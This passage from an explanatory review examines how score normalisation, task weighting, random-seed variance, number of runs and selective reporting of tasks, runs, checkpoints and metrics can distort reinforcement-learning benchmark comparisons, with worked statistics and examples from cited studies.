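Here X_ij is the score of algorithm i on task j, E is the average over runs, g_j rescales the score relative to reference algorithm k, and the weights q_jk sum to 1. An ordinary normalised average uses a single reference k and gives every task the weight 1/M.

Papers on Procgen often report PPO-normalised scores because most of the methods build on PPO. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few very high values dominate the mean of these scores. They recommend min-max scaling, which sets 0 and 1 to the estimated lowest and highest possible scores for each game. No game can then contribute more than 1, and readers can also compare methods that don't build on PPO.

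The choice of human reference also affects comparisons on the full Atari suite. Hafner and colleagues scored two older agents, Rainbow and IQN, in several ways. With the professional tester as the reference, Rainbow leads on the median (1.47 to 1.29) and the mean (9.12 to 8.85). With the human world record as the reference, IQN leads on the mean (0.21 to 0.17). The paper's text also gives IQN the lead on the tester-normalised mean, but its table shows Rainbow ahead.

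Agarwal and colleagues found that IQN has a larger share of runs than Rainbow above any threshold from twice the human score upward, while Rainbow has the larger share above lower thresholds. This helps explain the disagreement. Which agent is better depends on which scores a reader cares about.

Hafner and colleagues recommend dividing each game's score by the world record and capping the result at 1, so that no game can dominate the average. Agarwal and colleagues don't use records in their main analysis, because people set them over many hours of play, while researchers usually evaluate agents on 30 minutes of play.

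Some papers divide each method's score on a task by the best score among the displayed methods. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) does this on 50 continuous-control tasks and takes the median. It explains that the method with a median of exactly 1 matched the best score on 31 of the tasks, so it scored lower on the other 19. Adding or removing one strong method can also change every other method's scaled score.

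### Equal weights are a choice too

An unweighted average depends on how many tasks of each kind the suite contains. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that tasks that look different may test the same skill, so the average gives more weight to whichever skill the suite repeats. For example, the nine MuJoCo rows of a D4RL table use three simulated bodies, so if a method suits one of those bodies, its advantage is counted three times.

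Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which computes the task weights from a game between two imaginary players. One picks a mix of agents that scores as well as possible, and the other picks the mix of tasks that is hardest for those agents. At equilibrium, neither player gains by changing its mix, and the second player's mix gives those weights. Adding a copy of an existing task does not change the result, because the copies share the original's weight.

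"Re-evaluating Evaluation" (Balduzzi et al., 2018) applied Nash averaging, which gives agents and games unequal weights, to published scores of 20 agents on 54 Atari games. A human player and a random player were counted among the agents, and the human tied with the best programs for first place. The paper concluded that earlier claims of better-than-human performance came from a suite with many games that suited the programs of the time and few that tested specifically human skills. The finding covers only agents from 2018 or earlier and depends on the weights. It doesn't mean that any program played a particular game worse than its paper reported.

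Balduzzi and colleagues name several problems with Nash averaging. The weights depend on which agents are in the table, they can jump after a small change in the scores, and the user loses control over what counts as important. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which the method ranks seven prompts and puts all the weight on two tasks, 56% and 44%. The prompt that beats every other prompt in head-to-head comparisons comes last.

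*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested several ranking methods on simulated sampling from the scores of eight agents on all 57 Atari games. Nash averaging recovered the reference ranking poorly, and uniform averaging was one of the two worst methods. On 15 of the 57 games, the order of the agents differed strongly from the reference order, so a suite weighted towards those games could rank a different agent first.

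Lim and colleagues offer a simpler alternative for Atari 100k, the harmonic mean of an agent's average on the 13 easier games (E) and its average on the 13 harder ones (H):

Sym-HNS = 2 · E · H / (E + H)

An agent with averages of 10 and 1 scores 1.8, while one with 5.5 on both scores 5.5, although their ordinary means are equal. For the four-agent averages above, the ordinary mean is 1.10 and the formula gives about 0.34. The metric does reveal weaknesses, but Lim and colleagues propose it in the same paper as a new agent, JEDI, which ranks first on it and second on the conventional mean, IQM and optimality gap. They also split the games using the results of four particular agents. A reader can judge the critique of the mean on its merits and still want other groups to test the new metric.

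### Three checks on a lead in the average

The win rate is one of three checks that Oh proposes for such leads, all of which need only the per-task averages. Let δ_m be the lead on task m of the method with the better overall average.

| Check | Formula | Fragile if | Invented table, A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | mean of δ_m / standard deviation of δ_m | 0.2 or less | 3 / 12.7 = 0.24 |
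| Win rate | share of tasks with δ_m > 0 | 60% or less | 5/6 = 83% |
| Breakdown point | smallest share of tasks whose removal ends the lead | 20% or less | 1/6 = 17% |

Oh finds the breakdown point by removing tasks one at a time, starting with the one where the leader's advantage is largest, until the lead is gone. In the invented table, removing task 1 eliminates the lead. A passes the first two checks but fails the third, and Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails any check.

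The checks catch different problems. In the data from Henderson and colleagues, PPO's lead over TRPO on raw returns passes the checks for effect size (0.33) and breakdown point (25%), but its win rate is only 25% because PPO beats TRPO on HalfCheetah alone. The breakdown point check always passes on suites of four tasks or fewer, because the breakdown point cannot fall below 25% there.

The effect size doesn't show whether the lead is larger than chance would produce, because its standard deviation measures how much the lead varies from task to task, not from run to run. A method that gained only 0.1 points on every task would have an infinite effect size, because its lead would not vary.

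Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models on each (14 on the two time-series leaderboards). The leaderboards cover language models, speech recognition, vision-language models, video generation, tabular data and time-series forecasting, but not reinforcement learning.

| Leaderboard | Fragile pairs |
|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language) | 39% |
| Open VLM (vision-language) | 42% |
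| LiveBench (language) | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech) | 46% |
| VBench (video generation) | 54% |
| TabArena, regression | 58% |
| TabArena, multiclass | 59% |
| TabArena, binary | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 75% |

The pooled total is about 891 of 1,702 pairs, or 52%. The last two rows use the same models and datasets and differ only in the error measure. Squaring the errors gives more weight to the datasets where they are largest, much as raw returns give more weight to HalfCheetah.

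On HELM MMLU, which has 57 subjects, fragility was higher near the top of the ranking, where claims of being best are most common. Among the ten best models, 53% of pairs were fragile, compared with 20% among the best sixty. The rate was 30% with 7 sampled subjects and 39% with all 57, so using more subjects did not reduce it. Oh's explanation is that tasks in one benchmark often share sources and design, so additional tasks provide little independent evidence.

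The thresholds are conventions, and Oh tests how much they matter. Lowering the win-rate threshold to 50% leaves between 35% and 75% of pairs fragile, depending on the leaderboard. The paper's claim that the share of fragile pairs stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards, even under the most lenient single threshold, contradicts its own results, in which four of the ten are below 50% at the default settings.

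Oh accepts the objection that a practitioner who needs a model for average use can reasonably choose the one with the best average. A method with a fragile lead still has the best average on that benchmark. The checks also can't distinguish a weak method from a varied benchmark. If a suite deliberately mixes very different tasks, even a useful specialized method will win on some and lose on others, so its win rate will be low.

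These percentages don't apply to reinforcement learning, where chance alone can create or remove wins on individual tasks, but anyone with a complete per-task table can run the same checks. MeanQ-BBF beats the original BBF on 15 of 26 games, a win rate of 58%, which is just below Oh's threshold. Its win rate against the enlarged BBF, the comparison behind the 34% figure, is 73%.

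## How much of a reported gain can be chance?

Runs of the same algorithm produce different scores, so one method's average can be higher than another's because the method is better, because its runs happened to go well, or both. The size of the chance difference depends on how much single runs vary and how many of them the researchers average.

### Where the variation comes from

Results can vary because of random starting weights, luck in early exploration and, in many tasks, random events in the task itself. Henderson and colleagues call these sources of variation intrinsic. They call others extrinsic, such as the choice of code and settings, which mostly make results differ between research groups.

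*GzDRL* (2026), which presents training software built on the robot simulator Gazebo, isolates the effect of the seed. It reports ten training runs of PPO, a widely used algorithm, on a hovering task with the same hardware and settings. The learning curves coincided across the five runs that shared a seed but varied widely across the five with different seeds.

In most setups, reusing the same random seeds does not reproduce the same scores. Agarwal and colleagues trained one Atari agent, DER, in two batches of 100 runs that used the same 100 seeds, and found little correlation between the batches. They also argue that fixing the seeds would not solve the problem even if it made scores repeatable, because those scores would not show how the algorithm does with other seeds, and the chosen seeds may favor one algorithm over another.

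Scores often do not follow a bell curve. Across 100 runs per game, DER's scores were skewed in Kung-Fu Master, had a long tail in Frostbite and formed several peaks in Hero. A mean and a standard deviation describe such data poorly, and five runs can easily miss one of the peaks.

### The same algorithm against itself

Henderson and colleagues trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test comparing the groups gave p = 0.0016.

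That p-value is an average over the whole training curve, so it does not test the final scores. It also comes from only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. If it were an ordinary p-value, chance would produce one that small in about one of every 600 splits, so either this split was very unlucky or the averaging exaggerates the evidence. The experiment shows that seeds alone can create an apparent gain, but not how often they do.

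*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) estimates how often chance alone produces an apparent gain. Its opening example compares two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah, both from the same standard implementation of DDPG but presented as two unnamed algorithms. One looks clearly better, and Welch's t-test gives p = 0.031.

Colas and colleagues measured how often a test finds a difference where none exists. They repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, Welch's test found a false difference slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time. A test based on a bootstrap interval, which resamples the runs, did so about 10% of the time. Colas and colleagues suspect that Welch's test exceeds 5% because the scores seem to have two peaks.

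On these data, the false positive rate of Welch's test is therefore close to its nominal level. This does not help readers when a paper reports no test and, for example, only bolds the highest mean in a table.

### A hundred runs per game

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of chance on a whole benchmark suite, Atari 100k. They tested five influential algorithms for it (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) and a variant of DrQ with standard evaluation settings. They trained each of the six 100 times on each of the 26 games, for a total of 15,600 runs. These runs and a further batch for DER took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time.

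They then simulated what a research group with a normal budget might have reported. For each algorithm, they drew as many runs as its original paper had used (5 for DER, OTR and DrQ, 10 for SPR and 20 for CURL) and computed the median normalised score over the games. They repeated this 100,000 times. The spread of these medians shows what the same algorithm could have scored with other runs.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the published medians severely overestimate or underestimate the expected medians. They also found that DER may be better than OTR, although OTR has the higher published score. Chance does not explain every gap, since CURL's published score, for example, was the best of ten evaluations during training, which raises the score of any run.

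With few runs, the median is also biased, meaning that it is wrong on average and not just noisy. Suppose a suite has three games. An agent always scores 0.2 on the first and 1.0 on the third. On the second its true mean is 0.3, but a small experiment gives 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. The true median is 0.3. When the second game comes out at 0.5, the sample median is 0.5. When it comes out at 0.1, the first game becomes the middle one and the sample median is 0.2. The sample median therefore averages 0.35, which is too high because the first game's score keeps the median from falling below 0.2, while a high score on the second game counts in full.

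For SPR, the expected median with 5 runs is 0.03 higher than with 100 runs. SPR's improvement over the DrQ variant is 0.08, so the bias is more than a third of the gain. The bias's size and direction differ between algorithms, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison. The interquartile mean (IQM) is much less biased. Between 3 and 100 runs, SPR's expected median changes by 0.05 and its expected IQM by 0.006.

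Agarwal and colleagues estimate from the width of the 95% confidence intervals for the median that Atari 100k needs 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers assume are enough. They checked this by comparing SPR with itself after raising one copy's scores by a fixed percentage. With the median, it took 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. When they left the scores unchanged, the two copies could still differ by 20% with 100 runs each. Comparisons using the IQM needed fewer runs.

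These numbers come from one benchmark and mostly from one metric. Atari 100k is probably a noisy case, because agents get only two hours of play and a lucky early discovery matters a lot.

### How many runs a gain needs

A short formula gives the number of runs for other cases. Let σ be the standard deviation of a method's score from run to run, n the number of runs per method, and Δ the true gain. If both methods vary equally, the difference between their two means has a standard error of

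SE = σ√(2/n)

At the 5% level, a test counts a difference as significant when it exceeds z_α/2 · SE, where z_α/2 is 1.96. The observed difference scatters around the true gain Δ with the same standard error. Half of all experiments would fall below the threshold if Δ were exactly on it, so Δ has to be larger. For 80% of experiments to clear the threshold, Δ must exceed it by z_β · SE, where z_β is 0.84. This gives

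Δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) · σ√(2/n)

and, solved for n,

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²σ²/Δ²

The 80% is the test's power, its chance of detecting a real gain. At these settings the formula reduces to about 15.7 · (σ/Δ)².

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies the formula to language models, where runs of the same configuration had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99, since halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

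The same quantities show how much of a gain can be chance. The next table assumes normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Runs per method | Average gap between two equally good methods | Gap that chance exceeds one time in twenty | True gain that a test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
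| 20 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

With five runs each, two copies of the same method can be expected to differ by two or three points. The last column is optimistic for small experiments, because researchers must estimate σ from the same few runs. A t-test needs a true gain of about 10 points with five runs per method, and about 15 with three.

When the two methods vary by different amounts, the sum of their variances replaces 2σ². In the offline table by Zhou and colleagues, CQ2L leads CPI by 0.1 points on hopper-medium-replay, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.6. Detecting a true gain of that size would take about 2,300 runs of each method.

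Averaging over many tasks reduces noise. If nine tasks are equally noisy and the runs are independent, their average is a third as noisy as the score on a single task, so detecting a 2-point gain in the average takes 11 runs per task instead of 99. Averaging helps less when a few tasks with large scores dominate the average.

Ranking several methods is harder than comparing two, especially if the best ones perform similarly. Jordan and colleagues conclude that reliably finding the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of runs of each algorithm on each task.

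Researchers can also try to reduce σ. Verma reports one language-model setup in which storing numbers in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 cut the σ of the scores to about a third. Because n is proportional to σ², the same claim needed about 7 runs instead of 56.

### What small experiments miss and exaggerate

Low statistical power also hides real improvements. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG with different exploration methods on HalfCheetah. With five runs each, the means were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that a test with five runs each would miss a true gain of that size 51% of the time, and that one with ten runs each would miss it 19% of the time. With ten runs each, the means were 3,690 and 5,323, and p fell to 0.0037.

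Their 51% comes from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. With five runs and the two-sided test that most papers use, the gain would go undetected about two times in three. Agarwal and colleagues found the same problem on Atari 100k, where SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more.

A significant gain in a small experiment is usually an overestimate. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 5 points, a difference has to reach about 7.3 points to be significant. If the true gain is 3 points, only about one experiment in eight produces a difference that large, and the measured gain is then more than twice the true one. If authors mainly publish significant gains, readers will mostly see exaggerated ones.

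Groups that use a small trial to decide how many runs they need can choose too few. Colas and colleagues show that a standard deviation estimated from five runs is on average about 6% too low, and can easily be 40% too low. If the true gain is 0.9 standard deviations, the right number of runs is 17, but a group with the 40% underestimate would choose 7. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the trial, which is more than most papers use for their final results.

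### When three runs agree by accident

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, tested how quickly results settle on current hardware. CRAX is a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, in which agents must earn reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. It runs the simulation on a graphics chip, which makes many repeated runs practical. The team trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on eight tasks and measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval (the distance from the mean to either end) as a percentage of the mean.

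Averaged over the tasks, the half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it narrowed only slowly after that. Part of the early drop probably comes from the multiplier on the standard error, which for a standard 95% interval is 12.7 with two runs, 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five. The multiplier is so large with two or three runs because they give a poor estimate of the spread.

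Tomilin and colleagues therefore see little benefit in using more than five seeds on most tasks, though they use ten for their main results. Their advice is about the width of the interval, and five seeds may still be too few to tell two good methods apart. If they used standard intervals, a half-width of 22% at five seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean, and detecting a 10% gain would take around 50 runs.

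On two tasks, a robot arm reaching for a target and an agent pushing a block, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, and later runs differed from them. A reader could not have known this from the three-seed interval alone.

Occasional failures make this kind of accident likely. Tomilin and colleagues report that on the hardest tasks some agents never learn a useful policy, and the half-width there stays around 30% even with 20 seeds. If each run has a one-in-five chance of failing, a set of three runs will include no failures 51% of the time, a set of five 33%, and a set of ten 11%.

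### Language models trained with rewards

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and these runs are expensive to repeat. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports training a 35-billion-parameter model three times with each of two methods on machine learning development tasks. SPICE reached a success rate of 68.7 ± 0.6%, where ± is the standard deviation over the three runs, and a method that rewarded only the outcome reached 47.9 ± 1.0%. On tasks unlike those in training, the rates were 48.0 ± 1.0% and 43.0 ± 1.0%.

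This is much less variation than Verma's 5 points. One likely reason is that every run started from the same partly trained model, so only the task order and the model's random sampling differed. A 21-point gap is far beyond chance at this noise level. The 5-point gap also looks too large to be chance, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.0 from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 6.3.

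*RE-0* (2026) reports a large gain that appeared in only one of three training runs. It improves language models that write control programs for robots, using distillation, in which a model learns from example outputs instead of rewards. Like training on rewards, distillation involves randomness. On a task called spill, the model succeeded in 34 of 50 attempts before training and 50 of 50 after it. An ordinary test on those attempts would give a p-value below 0.0001. After each of two more training runs with other seeds, the model succeeded in 33 of 50. The other retrained tasks improved in every run, one of them from 4 of 50 to between 31 and 44.

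The test goes wrong because the 50 attempts measure only how good that one trained model is. Even with more attempts, the test could not show whether the training method would produce an equally good model again.

A small test set can still mislead on its own. Verma describes a model that answered 66.7% of about 36 trivia questions correctly but 55.6% of a set of 500. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±16 points with 36 questions and ±4.4 points with 500. Verma warns that the σ in the formula must come from independent training runs, not from the uncertainty of a limited test set or the variation between checkpoints of one run.

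Verma thinks most small gains reported for language models would not survive this calculation, because researchers usually report one or three runs. This is a practitioner's judgement, not based on a count. The report is also inconsistent about how many runs a 5-point gain needs. A caption describes the gain as defensible with three runs, but the table above it labels three runs "suggestive" and lists 16 as the number needed.

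### How many runs papers use

Agarwal and colleagues list how many runs each of 18 earlier papers used for its Atari 100k results. Six papers used 3 runs, nine used 5, two used 10 and one used 20. Henderson and colleagues made a similar list of seven papers on simulated-robot tasks. Five of those used between 3 and 9 runs, and the other two averaged only their best runs.

A comparable count for 2025 and 2026 does not seem to exist. Individual papers from these years suggest that the habit has changed little.

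| Runs per entry | Papers from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3 | *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*; *MLToolBench* |
| 5 | Zhou and colleagues; *Simulus*; *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, for most methods |
| 8 | Houssaini and colleagues |
| 10 | *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*; Tomilin and colleagues |
| 50 or 100 | Berthelot and colleagues |

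These papers are not a random sample, so the table cannot show what share of the field uses each number of runs. It does show that 3 to 10 runs remain common, and that a group can do 100 when its tasks need little compute.

Computing time explains much of the difference. At 100 runs per game, the full Atari suite would take over 20,000 days of GPU time for one algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues completed their whole evaluation on CRAX, covering eight algorithms, eight tasks and three difficulty levels, in two weeks on one GPU. They estimate that it would have taken close to a year on an older benchmark that runs its simulations on CPUs.

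## Which choices about what to show can tilt a table?

When researchers decide what to report before they see the scores, random errors favour the new method about as often as the baseline. If they decide afterwards, they tend to keep the lucky scores, so the errors favour the new method. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, call choices about design, analysis and reporting "researcher degrees of freedom". They consider this freedom valuable and see a problem only when researchers make or change these choices after they know the results.

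At least six choices can tilt a benchmark table: the tasks, runs, checkpoint, metric, training length and environment settings. If each had only two defensible options, there could be 2⁶ = 64 different tables for one algorithm. Most of the options have ordinary practical reasons, such as limited computing time.

### Which tasks

Castro tested how much the choice of Atari games matters by comparing DQN, the first deep reinforcement learning agent to play many Atari games well, with Rainbow, a later agent that adds several improvements to DQN. Castro trained both with five runs per game and computed the interquartile mean, with its confidence interval, over different subsets of the games. The ranking changed dramatically from subset to subset. Papers often use a subset to save computing time, and Castro notes that the subsets vary a lot.

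Henderson and colleagues report simulated-robot scores in which DDPG leads on HalfCheetah but comes last on the other three tasks. They write that a paper showing only HalfCheetah would give an unfair picture of DDPG. They also suggest this could happen innocently, because researchers pick the tasks they know from experience.

Dropping tasks can have a strong effect. Suppose a group compares its new method with an equally good one on twelve independent tasks and prints only the eight on which its own method did best. On average, the new method has the higher mean on about six of the eight. It wins all eight whenever it won at least eight of the original twelve, which has a 19% chance by the earlier coin-flip calculation. If the group had chosen the eight tasks in advance, the chance of winning all of them would be 1 in 256.

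Researchers have the most freedom to choose which results to show when a benchmark has many tasks and no agreed subset. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) surveys papers on SMAC, a set of StarCraft combat scenarios in which several agents must cooperate. The papers used 39 scenarios between them, but most reported only a few each. This leaves room for selective reporting but isn't evidence that anyone left out a bad result. Scenario labels are also a poor guide to what a selection tests, since several supposedly difficult scenarios turned out to be easy for simple algorithms in which each agent learns on its own.

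Fixed subsets of games remove part of this freedom. Castro points to Atari-5 and Atari-10, sets of five and ten games that other researchers chose statistically so that results on them predict results on the whole suite. Early Atari researchers tuned their algorithms on five games and tested them on the others, but many researchers now tune and test on the same games. An algorithm can then look better than it would on new games, even if the researchers report every game they tried.

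### Which runs

Researchers can also train more agents than they report. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of how Atari agents vary, describes the choice of seeds as a possible source of bias, because researchers can make many comparisons without realising it. Henderson and colleagues list two papers that averaged only their best runs. The paper that introduced the algorithm A3C used the best five, and the one that introduced ACKTR used the best two or three. Both evidently disclosed this, since Henderson and colleagues could list it.

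If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best five of ten runs lie, on average, 1.54, 1.00, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.12 standard deviations above the true mean. Averaging only those five therefore overstates the mean by 0.74 standard deviations on average. The table gives other cases, with the effect in points for a method whose runs have a standard deviation of 5.

| Runs reported | Inflation in standard deviations | Inflation in points |
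|---|---|---|
| Best 3 of 5 | 0.55 | 2.8 |
| Best 5 of 10 | 0.74 | 3.7 |
| Best 2 of 5 | 0.83 | 4.1 |
| Best 3 of 10 | 1.07 | 5.3 |
| Best 1 of 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |

Adding more runs does not remove the bias from reporting only the best half, whose average settles at about 0.80 standard deviations too high as the total grows. Selection also makes the results look steadier than they are, because the best five of ten runs vary only about 60% as much as all ten.

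Reporting only a new method's best runs can make it look better than its baseline when it is not. If the two methods perform equally well and each has five unselected runs, the new method leads by more than 6.2 points about one time in 40. If its five runs are the best of ten and the baseline's are unselected, it leads by that much about one time in five.

Some researchers defend reporting the best run because a company that needs one good agent could train ten and keep the best. Agarwal and colleagues answer that "train N agents and keep the best" is a different algorithm, which they call A^N. Training it takes N times as much computing, and its result is also random. Researchers evaluating it have to repeat the whole procedure several times and average the results. They should also give the baseline N attempts, or the comparison will favor A^N because of its extra computing.

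### Which checkpoint

Researchers usually test an agent at intervals during training, and because its score does not rise steadily, the last test is often not the best. Agarwal and colleagues consider it relatively safe to average the scores of the final training episodes. Other papers report the highest test score from any point in training, a practice that goes back at least to the 2015 DQN paper.

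Taking the maximum inflates the score because the highest of several noisy measurements usually has an error in its favor. It also rewards instability. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of an algorithm that quickly reaches a high return and then diverges, so that its performance collapses, yet looks successful when judged by its maximum.

Reporting an agent's best score from several tests during training can change its place in a ranking. CURL's published score on Atari 100k was the best of ten such tests, while the published score of the older agent DER did not use a maximum. On the median, CURL appeared to beat DER. When Agarwal and colleagues rescored their own DER runs by CURL's protocol, DER's scores were far above those published for CURL. They conclude that the difference in protocol had reversed the ranking and that DER is probably the better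 agent.

SUNRISE, which trains an ensemble of agents, also reported maximums, but over configurations of the algorithm's settings. Its paper tried eight configurations, with three runs each, and kept the best one separately for every game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this with DER by adding a dummy setting with no effect on the algorithm. Any gain from picking the best of the eight identical configurations therefore came from selection alone, and that gain accounted for much of SUNRISE's improvement over DER.

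With normally distributed scores, the highest of eight three-run averages is expected to be about 0.82 single-run standard deviations above the true mean. This bias recurs on every game, so averaging over the 26 games does not remove it.

Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) built *CORL*, a library of offline reinforcement learning algorithms, and trained ten algorithms on 30 D4RL tasks with four runs each. They published both the score of the last trained policy and the best score during training. The table shows the averages over all tasks, with ranks in brackets.

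| Algorithm | Last score | Best score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 76.0 (1) | 90.1 (1) | 14 |
| AWAC | 62.0 (2) | 76.9 (2) | 15 |
| IQL | 61.9 (3) | 76.5 (3) | 15 |
| Decision Transformer | 48.3 (4) | 54.6 (9) | 6 |
| SAC-N | 44.2 (5) | 54.8 (7) | 11 |
| EDAC | 43.7 (6) | 60.1 (4) | 16 |
| Behavioural cloning on the best 10% of the data | 43.1 (7) | 55.2 (6) | 12 |
| Behavioural cloning | 38.0 (8) | 51.3 (10) | 13 |
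| CQL | 37.6 (9) | 55.8 (5) | 18 |
| TD3+BC | 37.2 (10) | 54.6 (8) | 17 |

The choice of checkpoint does not change the top three or which algorithm is best, but it changes the middle of the table a good deal. Decision Transformer, which gains least, falls from fourth to ninth, though the scores in fifth to ninth place are within 1.3 points of each other, and four runs are too few to separate them.

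The differences are larger on the three Maze2d tasks, in which a simulated ball must navigate a maze. SAC-N has the highest average last score on these tasks (141) but the fourth-highest average best score (151). TD3+BC averages 62 by last score and 149 by best score. In the smallest maze, CQL ends training at −8.9, slightly worse than random behaviour, but its best score is 92.

Mixing best and last scores distorts a table the most. TD3+BC ranks tenth of ten methods by last score, but it would rank fourth if a paper compared its best score with the other methods' last scores. Best scores are also questionable in offline reinforcement learning because finding the best checkpoint requires testing policies in the simulator, and offline methods are meant for cases where such testing is impossible or costly.

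Tarasov and colleagues publish the full training logs so that other researchers don't have to rely on either number.

### Which metric

Henderson and colleagues ran two implementations of the algorithm TRPO, from the software libraries rllab and OpenAI Baselines, and scored both by average return and by maximum average return. On Hopper, Baselines led on average return, 2,965 to 2,021, but rllab led on maximum average return, 3,229 to 3,034. On HalfCheetah, rllab led on both metrics, by about 2,500 points on the average and 4,150 on the maximum.

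Papers that use TRPO as a baseline have differed in whether they report average or maximum returns. Henderson and colleagues list three published results for TRPO on Hopper after the same number of training iterations. One is an average return of 1,183, and the others are maximum returns of 2,486 and 3,669. Differences in code and settings also contribute to this threefold range. An author who compares a new method's maximum with an earlier paper's average will overstate the gain even if both numbers are correct.

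The return can also be misleading. In Swimmer, a simulated body can reach a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without learning to swim. A learning curve that climbs to that level looks like success, so Henderson and colleagues recommend showing videos of the learned behaviour next to the returns.

Authors can also be selective about the aggregate score, for example by computing the mean, median and interquartile mean and putting the most favourable one in the abstract. Readers can detect this only if the paper also reports the other two, or the scores needed to compute them.

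### How long to train

An algorithm that learns quickly and then levels off will beat a slower one early in training but may lose to it later, so the researcher who sets the length of training influences the ranking.

Castro lists Atari experiments of 400,000, 4 million, 40 million, 100 million and 200 million frames, and attributes most of the variation to computing budgets and some of it to arbitrary choice. Castro also cites work by other researchers showing that the ranking of algorithms can depend strongly on training length, and thinks the scientific question should determine how long to train. It also helps to train for longer than the benchmark requires, as the developers of BBF, an agent for the short Atari 100k benchmark, did to check that it had not been fitted to the short version and could keep improving.

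McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SoK*, a review of deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity. They trained the algorithm PPO to defend a simulated computer network, using four settings and 20 runs of each. After 2.5 million steps, performance had roughly levelled off with two of the settings and was still improving with the other two. A paper that reported results at that point would give a ranking that longer training might change.

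Equal training length is not enough to make results comparable. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* collected published scores for QMIX, a widely used cooperative algorithm, on four SMAC scenarios at 2 million steps and found that they differed considerably between papers.

### Which environment settings

Two papers can report results on the same game but train on different versions of it. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and training software can end an episode either when the game is over or each time the agent loses a life. If episodes end at every lost life, the agent learns that losing one cuts off all future reward, which gives it a strong reason to stay alive. Castro compared the two settings with DQN and found that they can produce very different scores.

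By default, the libraries CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end the episode when the agent loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. A researcher who keeps the default may therefore make this choice without knowing it. The risk is greatest when authors copy the baseline's scores from a paper that used a different library, because part of the difference between the columns may then come from the default.

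Castro found that settings other than life loss can also change DQN's performance substantially. These settings determine how many frames each action lasts, how many past frames the agent sees, and whether it chooses among all 18 joystick actions or only those that matter in the game.

Unusual settings can also work against the new method. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the code for the Atari agent DrQ had it make 5% of its moves at random during testing, instead of the standard 0.1%. Random moves usually lose points, so this probably lowered DrQ's scores.

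When researchers build the environment themselves, they have even more freedom. McFadden and colleagues retrained a published agent that searches websites for a common security flaw. The original environment described several different situations to the agent in the same way. When the team made those descriptions distinct, the share of flaws found rose from 75.2% to 85.3% over 20 runs, although the confidence intervals overlap. Readers could easily mistake such a gain for an improvement in the learning algorithm.

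### How common is selective reporting?

No audit seems to have measured selective reporting across deep reinforcement learning papers, though a less visible one may exist. Such an audit would be difficult because it would require comparing what researchers ran with what they published, and few groups release logs of every experiment. The cases above show that selection can change rankings, but not how often it does.

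The closest evidence from within the field is about missing information. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. Two reviewers rated each paper for eleven pitfalls, and when they disagreed about severity, they generally gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. Three of the pitfalls relate to the choices above.

| What the papers reported | Missing | Partial | Complete |
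|---|---|---|---|
| Several training runs and how they vary | 38 | 6 | 22 |
| Evidence that training had levelled off | 28 | 19 | 19 |
| The algorithm's settings | 21 | 24 | 21 |

In 38 of the 66 papers (58%), readers could not tell whether a score came from a typical run or a lucky one. But a group that reports one run may have trained only one agent, and so had no other runs to choose from. The review also covers only one area of application, where researchers mostly build their own environments, so its percentages may not hold for papers on Atari or simulated robots.

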